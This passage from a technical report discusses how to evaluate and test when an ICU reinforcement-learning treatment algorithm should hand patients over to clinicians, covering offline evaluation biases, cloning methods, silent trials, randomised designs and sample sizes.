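Methods that predict outcomes with a model use all the records and their estimates vary less, but they can be consistently wrong. In Gottesman and colleagues' data, 21% of patients died, which corresponds to a value of about 30 for the doctors' policy. A value of 50 would require that nobody died. Their model's estimates for the learned policy reached 70, which would require that nobody died and stays were about half as long. Doubly robust methods combine a model with importance sampling. Under one of these methods, the learned policy seemed to do better than the doctors, but the advantage disappeared under a similar method that used no model.

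### Estimates that change with the assumptions

Such results can depend heavily on choices that have little to do with patients. In more than 17,000 evaluation runs on public sepsis data, *Position* (2024) found that the performance of learned policies varied greatly with the measure of success and the definition of states and rewards, and that random policies sometimes did better than learned ones. Chun (2026), in *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, compared three ways of learning vasopressor doses from 54,551 ICU stays. All three produced plausible doses, but the estimates of their value were so uncertain that the confidence intervals overlapped.

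ICU-Sepsis, a public simulation built from real records, estimates a treatment's effect in a given state only if doctors gave that treatment more than 20 times in that state. About 13% of the 17,825 combinations of state and treatment meet this threshold. For the rest, the simulation assumes by default that the rare treatment has the average effect of the common ones in that state. Users can instead choose a setting in which every rare treatment leads to death.

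Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, ran the same policies under both settings:

| Policy | Survival if rare treatments are average | Survival if rare treatments are fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' usual choices | 78% | 42% |
| Doses chosen at random | 78% | 1% |

With the default setting, random dosing is as good as treatment by a doctor. Neither setting is realistic, but together they give a range. The lower figure holds regardless of how well rare treatments work, and the upper one holds if they are no better than the common treatments. Alif and colleagues count one policy as better than another only if its lowest possible value is above the other's highest. Among comparisons where rare treatments matter, 46.3% passed this test. When they dropped the assumption that rare treatments have no hidden advantage, 6.6% passed, and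 no policy was certain to beat even random dosing.

This seriously limits tests of handover rules on the simulation. A doctor who takes over from a stale policy may well choose something unusual for a patient with those readings, such as no fluid at a pressure of 57. If that choice is rare in the records, the default setting gives it the average effect of the usual treatments, so the simulated outcome would not show any benefit from the doctor's insight about the woman's heart.

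Even a statistically significant gain in outcomes can reflect how sick patients were on arrival rather than how well they were treated. Rhee's learned policy for stroke patients appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101, on a scale where the best and worst final outcomes are 1.4 points apart. The gain was tiny but statistically significant ($p = 0.0002$). Rhee then predicted each patient's outcome from their condition on arrival and rewarded only the difference from that prediction. The gain fell to 0.0025, which could easily be chance. This correction may also remove about a quarter of any real treatment effect, but that is too little to explain the drop.

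Withdrawal of treatment can distort dead-end flags. It can also distort a treatment policy learned from ICU records, because the records often don't label the switch to comfort care. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, found that one model had learned to lower the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, although rising lactate signals worsening shock. They warn that standard measures, including fitted Q-evaluation, can't detect this failure. A handover study would have a related problem if a doctor took over, recognised that the patient was dying and agreed with the family to stop treatment, because the records would show a handover followed by a death.

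### Testing a rule with the model that built it

A handover rule picks whoever has the higher estimated value, so it also picks up the model's errors. Suppose the algorithm and the clinician are in truth equally good in every state, and the model's estimate of the difference between them has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The rule chooses whichever looks better. If the same model then scores the rule, it will appear to beat the clinician alone by an average of

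$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 2 \text{ points},$$

although the true gain is zero. The rule has selected the model's lucky errors, and the same errors reappear in the score.

Rhee measured this kind of inflation across about 450 training runs and found that the learning programs assigned their own policies values 5 to 131 times those from a separately fitted evaluation. Pei and colleagues were more careful with their language-model system for sepsis, fitting the evaluation models separately from the one that chooses the doses. Two evaluation methods then both predicted that the system would do better than the doctors.

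Training separate models on separate patients removes errors due to chance, because a new sample has different ones, but not errors that come from how doctors chose treatments. In the earlier example of septic shock with unrecorded phases, a second model fitted to new patients from the same hospital would overrate the always-fluid algorithm just as much as the first. Both models would rate leaving the woman with the algorithm at 20:00 above handing her over. Zhao says more generally that agreement between estimators is a useful check but doesn't justify ignoring the assumptions they share.

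## What kind of study could measure the effect of handover timing?

Researchers can measure the effect of handover timing in the same way as the effect of starting a drug earlier or later. They compare survival when a clinician takes over soon after the signal with survival when the clinician takes over some hours later.

Describing the ideal randomised trial first helps in designing a study of handover timing, whether the study uses old records or a new experiment. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, call this the target trial. Patients treated by an algorithm might enter the trial at their first handover signal and be randomly assigned to have a clinician take over either within an hour or between one and four hours later. The outcome would be death within 28 days. Entry, assignment to a strategy and the start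 of follow-up must happen at the same moment. Hansford and colleagues cite a review of 200 observational drug studies, more than 75% of which had an avoidable bias because these moments did not coincide.

### Copying each patient into every strategy

When the signal sounds, the records don't yet show which strategy a patient will follow. Cloning, censoring and weighting is a way around this, which Gaber, Ghazarian and colleagues (2024), in *De‐Mystifying the Clone‐Censor‐Weight Method for Causal Research Using Observational Data*, set out in three steps:

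1. Copy each patient at the start into every strategy that fits their data so far.
2. Stop following a copy (censor it) as soon as the patient's real course departs from that copy's strategy.
3. Give the remaining copies more weight, so that they also represent similar patients whose copies dropped out.

Suppose the signal sounds at 20:00 for three patients:

| What happened | Early copy (takeover by 21:00) | Late copy (takeover from 21:00 to midnight) |
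|---|---|---|
| A: takeover at 20:30, survived | Followed, survives | Censored at 20:30 |
| B: takeover at 23:00, died next day | Censored at 21:00 | Followed, dies |
| C: died at 20:40, before any takeover | Dies | Dies |

Patient C's death counts under both strategies, because C's care was still consistent with both at 20:40. A simple comparison would exclude C or count the death only under late handover, which would cause immortal time bias.

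The third step is needed because clinicians probably reach the sickest patients first. Suppose clinicians take over a quarter of patients with a certain set of readings within the hour. Each early copy that remains after 21:00 gets a weight of $1/0.25 = 4$, and each late copy gets $1/0.75 \approx 1.33$. Researchers can update the weights as often as the data allow. *Timing of nebulized colistimethate sodium following bronchodilator airway conditioning in hospital-acquired pneumonia* compares starting an inhaled antibiotic within 90 minutes with starting it later, and estimates the chance of censoring in five-minute steps. A handover study would need a similar time scale.

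Hansford and colleagues describe a case in which cloning corrected a misleading result. In a simple analysis of colon cancer records, patients who had a shorter course of chemotherapy died at 3.33 times the rate of those who had a longer one. After cloning, the ratio of the death rates was 0.96, the same as in a randomised trial. The exact match is partly luck, since the confidence interval ran from 0.43 to 2.14.

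The method assumes that the records include everything that affects both the time of takeover and survival. It also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of patient has some chance of both an early and a late takeover. If very few patients of some kind follow a strategy, their weights become very large and the estimate becomes unstable. Gaber and colleagues add that a strategy such as "within an hour" can be ambiguous, because it treats a takeover after five minutes the same as one after 55.

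### Comparing now with next

Cloning works well for a few strategies, but a hospital may want to compare hundreds of handover thresholds. *Learning When-to-Treat Policies* (Nie, Brunskill and Wager, 2019) presents an estimator for this kind of comparison. It covers decisions made only once, so it suits permanent handover but not control that passes back and forth.

Let $\mu_{\text{now}}(s,t)$ be the expected outcome if a clinician takes over at step $t$, for patients with history $s$ who are still under the algorithm. Let $\mu_{\text{next}}(s,t)$ be the expected outcome for the same patients if the clinician takes over one step later. The advantage of acting now is

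$$\delta(s,t) = \mu_{\text{now}}(s,t) - \mu_{\text{next}}(s,t).$$

The value of a rule that hands over at time $\tau$, compared with never handing over, is the sum of these advantages from $\tau$ to the last decision $T$:

$$V_{\text{rule}} - V_{\text{never}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{never}}\Big[\sum_{t=\tau}^{T} \delta(s_t,t)\Big].$$

The average is over the histories patients would have if nobody ever took over. In the earlier example, 70 in 100 patients like the woman survive if a clinician takes over at 20:00, 64 if the takeover is at midnight, and 55 if the algorithm continues to the end. Suppose 58 survive if the clinician takes over at 04:00, when the last decision is made. The three advantages are then 6, 6 and 3, which add up to the full gain of 15. They don't depend on the rule being tested, so researchers can estimate them once and reuse them for every threshold.

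SLTD also compares acting now with waiting, but it applies its handover rule again after waiting. Here, waiting means the clinician always takes over at the next step.

The estimation has three steps:

1. Fit models of $\mu_{\text{now}}$, $\mu_{\text{next}}$ and the chance of a handover at each step. For each patient, use models fitted to other patients.
2. Correct the predicted advantages using the real outcomes of patients who had a handover at that step or the next.
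3. Add up the corrected advantages for each candidate rule, weighting patients still under the algorithm to represent those who have already left it. Choose the rule with the highest total.

The correction in step 2 divides each prediction error by the chance of the handover that produced it. Suppose the model predicts 70% survival after a handover now, the truth is 60%, and a quarter of such patients have a handover now. Each survivor among them adds $(100-70)/0.25 = 120$ points, each death adds $(0-70)/0.25 = -280$, and everyone else adds nothing. The average correction is

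$$0.25 \times (0.6 \times 120 - 0.4 \times 280) = -10,$$

which exactly cancels the model's error. This score is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the outcome models or the handover probabilities are right. Nie and colleagues point out that their whole estimator is not doubly robust in the usual sense, because nothing corrects errors in the weights in step 3.

The estimator also requires overlap and complete records of the reasons for handover. In an ICU, it must allow for patients who die while waiting. If 3% die before midnight and 66% of the rest would survive with a takeover at midnight, the survival rate with waiting is $0.97 \times 66\% \approx 64\%$. Leaving out the early deaths would shrink the advantage of acting at 20:00 from 6 percentage points to 4. Nie and colleagues provide a version that includes deaths, but it doesn't correct errors in the estimated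 probability of dying.

The estimator was tested only in simulations, where it was more accurate than simple reweighting. A standard doubly robust method did slightly better at evaluating a single fixed rule, so a hospital considering only one threshold would have little reason to use the new estimator.

### A related question: when to discharge

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (Simha, Ortholand and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar timing problem, when to move a patient from the ICU to an ordinary ward. The study used 82,480 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database, and reconsidered the discharge decision every 12 hours.

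They used the g-formula, which simulates patients instead of reweighting real ones. They fitted models of how 18 measurements change during a stay and of the risk of death, then simulated patients under each discharge strategy. ICU monitoring stops at discharge, so they used a separate model for later deaths, based on measurements taken before the patient left.

| Strategy | Estimated deaths within 90 days | Average ICU stay |
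|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | 19.1% | 3.4 days |
| Discharge everyone on day 3 | 17.4% | 3 days |
| Discharge unless severely unstable | 18.0% | 1.8 days |
| Discharge only if 15 criteria are all met | 86.0% | 40.6 days |

The first row is reassuring, because 20.1% of the real patients died. The last row is not believable, because only 0.8% of real stays lasted more than 30 days, so the models were extrapolating far beyond the data, and no discharge in the records matched this strategy.

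The third row looks more useful because the estimated reduction in deaths was statistically significant. But although 3,476 real discharges matched the strategy in the first 12 hours, fewer than ten did at later decision points. The strategy is also hard to defend clinically, because it counts blood pressure as a reason to stay in the ICU only below 50 mmHg, and the data don't include medications. The woman, at 57 mmHg and on norepinephrine, would go to an ordinary ward unless another of her measurements counted as a reason to stay. Simha and colleagues say their results need more clinical investigation before anyone uses them to guide care.

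Their checks are more useful for a handover study than their mortality estimates. The last two strategies agreed with doctors on about 60% of decisions or more, but when Simha and colleagues separated decisions to keep a patient from decisions to discharge one, they found that nearly all the agreement was on keeping patients. Similarly, a rule that hands over at 5% of steps could match the records 95% of the time without matching a single handover.

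### Why old ICU records are not enough

The Boston records contain real discharges, but ordinary ICU records contain no handovers from an algorithm to a clinician, because clinicians made all the decisions. There is no overlap, so neither cloning nor the when-to-treat estimator can measure the effect of a handover from these records.

The main quantity to measure is the effect of a clinician taking over at 20:00 instead of midnight from an algorithm that has been treating the patient. This effect depends on whether the clinician has already been following the patient, and on their having to answer a signal, reach the bed and work out what the algorithm has been doing. Researchers could look for patients whose early doses happened to match the algorithm's policy and call the first mismatch a handover, but the same doctors may have been following these patients all along, and nobody had to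 take those steps.

Even after a hospital starts using a handover system, a fixed threshold limits what researchers can learn from its records, because patients with the same score all get the same decision. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) suggest comparing cases just above the threshold with cases just below it. If those cases are otherwise similar, a sudden jump in outcomes at the threshold is the effect of deferring. They tested this regression discontinuity design on single predictions, using one artificial dataset and four real ones.

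A patient just below the threshold at 20:00 may cross it an hour later, so the jump in outcomes at the threshold would partly measure the effect of delaying handover. That estimate would be useful, but only for patients near the threshold. At a well-chosen threshold, the benefits of handing over barely outweigh the drawbacks, so a small jump there wouldn't mean that handovers are useless for patients with higher scores.

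Delays that occur because the doctor is busy elsewhere could also help measure the effect of handover timing, since they have little to do with how sick the waiting patient is. However, everyone's care may be worse on busy nights.

### Running the system silently

In a silent trial, a system runs on current patients in real time, but clinicians don't see its output. *The silent trial* describes one for a program that detects blocked kidneys in infants. The program's AUROC had been 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50 in the silent trial. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After the developers corrected for these changes, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

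A silent handover system would log each call it would have made to a clinician. Researchers could count the calls per day and compare their timing with when the doctors acted. If the system would have called at 20:00 and the doctor ordered a heart scan at 21:30, the call might have brought the order forward by up to 90 minutes. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends also checking for slow output, missing data and patients the model can't support. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance on silent evaluation, so hospitals would have to set their own standards for such a trial.

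Silent running can't measure the benefit of a handover, because none takes place. It may also underestimate how many calls to expect. The doctors choose every dose, so patients don't reach the states that the algorithm's mistakes would have caused. If a doctor had been treating the woman all day, she might never have received so much fluid.

### Simulating the takeover

In a simulation, researchers can compare early and late takeovers of the same patient. They could start from the mannequin study in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, whose experiments took about an hour per physician. In the related eye-tracking paper, Nagendran and colleagues report that doctors who tried out the six cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe ratings. A handover version could have an algorithm treat the mannequin through a simulated afternoon, then call half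 the physicians at 20:00 and the other half at midnight.

Such a study could measure how long physicians take to understand the case and start an effective treatment. The earlier 90-minute example used guesses for these times. The study could also compare different handover messages. But the mannequin improves or deteriorates as programmed, so the results couldn't show how many real patients an earlier takeover would save.

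### Randomising at the signal

The most direct test would randomise real patients. When the signal sounds, a computer would assign each patient to immediate handover or a short delay. Any differences between the groups at that point would be due to chance, including differences nobody had measured, such as a weak heart. Researchers should compare the groups as assigned, even if doctors take over treatment early for some patients in the delay group. Leaving those patients out would remove many of the patients who got worse while waiting.

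Zhao recommends a related design, the micro-randomised trial, for programmes such as phone apps that encourage exercise. These trials can randomise the same person many times. An ICU trial could randomise at every signal if it measured an outcome soon afterwards, such as kidney function over the next day. But if a patient died after five signals, researchers couldn't attribute the death to any one delay, so a trial of mortality should randomise each patient once, at the first signal.

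### When is a delay ethical?

Zhao notes that rapid randomisation may be acceptable for a phone-based programme but unethical for a high-risk treatment. Delaying a handover is easiest to justify when doctors don't know whether immediate handover is better. They may often be unsure if most signals are false alarms and each call takes a doctor away from another patient. They would not be unsure about the woman at 20:00 if her chart already showed a failing heart.

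The delay must also end well before the last safe handover point. In the 90-minute example, the system has to call the clinician by 14:45. If the signal sounds at 14:10, a 15-minute delay still leaves 20 minutes. If it sounds at 14:40, the same delay would run past 14:45, so the patient should not enter the trial.

The algorithm shouldn't give any irreversible treatment during the delay, so a dose like the woman's second 600 mL would have to wait. Staff should be able to take over at any time, and the delay should end automatically if blood pressure or oxygen crosses a preset limit. An independent committee should be able to stop the trial if patients in one group are clearly doing worse. The trial would also need an approved way of enrolling people who are too ill to consent.

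A safer version of the trial would add an earlier signal to a system already in use. The system would hand over half the patients at the new signal and the rest at the usual one. No patient would wait longer for a handover than usual, although some handovers in the early group would be unnecessary.

### How many patients?

For deaths, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2},$$

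where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the death rates in the two groups. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose, as before, that handover lowers mortality from 40% to 30% among drifting patients and leaves it at 5% among stable ones.

| Who is randomised | Share drifting | Death rates compared | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged by a perfect signal | 100% | 40% and 30% | 353 |
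| Patients flagged by the system in the 1,000-patient example | 79% | 32.6% and 24.7% | 511 |
| Patients flagged by a signal that is right half the time | 50% | 22.5% and 17.5% | 1,000 |
| All patients | 20% | 12% and 10% | 3,834 |

The figure of 353 assumes a trigger that never flags a stable patient. Stable patients gain nothing from a handover in this example, so including them reduces the average difference between the groups. If only one signal in nine were genuine, the trial would need roughly 10,000 patients per group, more than it would need if it randomised everyone.

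Randomising patients at the signal saves less work than the table makes it appear, because hospitals would have to monitor about 3,530 patients to find 706 who drift, if 20% do. A trial of all patients would enrol 7,668, about five times the 1,514 that ACTiVE randomised in seven ICUs.

A difference of 10 percentage points is also very optimistic for a short delay. The 40% and 30% are mortality rates without and with a handover, and a patient whose handover comes half an hour late should still get most of the benefit. If the delay raised mortality only from 30% to 32%, the trial would need about 8,400 patients per group, even with a perfect signal.

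A short-term outcome would need far fewer patients. Suppose the time spent in shock over the next four hours has a standard deviation of 60 minutes, and immediate handover shortens it by 15. The trial would then need

$$2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \left(\frac{60}{15}\right)^2 \approx 251$$

patients per group. Zhao says that researchers who use a substitute outcome should explain the evidence linking it to patient benefit. Blood pressure alone would be a poor choice, because norepinephrine can mask deterioration.

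### From records to bedside

Zhao arranges the evidence for healthcare reinforcement learning in a six-rung ladder. Each rung depends on the ones below it but doesn't replace them. The table applies the ladder to handover timing.

| Rung | What a handover study has to establish | Suitable work |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | What counts as a handover, a delay and a good outcome | Review with ICU staff |
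| Identification | Whether similar patients had handovers at different times | Overlap checks, separately for each decision |
| Estimation | Which timing rule appears best | Cloning, the when-to-treat estimator or the g-formula |
| Stress testing | Whether the result survives hidden confounding and slow takeovers | Sensitivity analyses, simulated busy nights |
| Prospective study | Whether the system helps real staff and patients | Silent running, then randomisation at the signal |
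| Lifecycle | Whether the benefit lasts | Monitoring, with new tests after major changes |

Simulated takeovers fit best between stress testing and the prospective study, since they involve real clinicians but not real patients. Hospitals could run them at the same time as a silent trial. The second and third steps are difficult for studying handover because they need records that will exist only after some hospital has used a system that hands over to clinicians.

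Whatever the design, later researchers will be able to study timing only if the system logs the right details. Zhao recommends recording response times, overrides and how the system presents its advice. For handover, the log should include:

- the patient data available at each decision, with the time of each measurement;
- the handover score, threshold and software version, including when the system didn't call;
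- the randomised assignment and its probability;
- when the signal sounded, when somebody saw it, when the clinician arrived and when the first effective treatment began;
- how many other patients were waiting for the same clinician;
- doses the patient actually received, as well as those ordered;
- what the clinician found at the bedside, such as the result of a heart scan;
- takeovers without a signal, dismissed signals and the time of any return to the algorithm;
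- any decision to limit treatment or begin comfort care, and when staff made it;
- the doses the algorithm would have recommended after the clinician took over.
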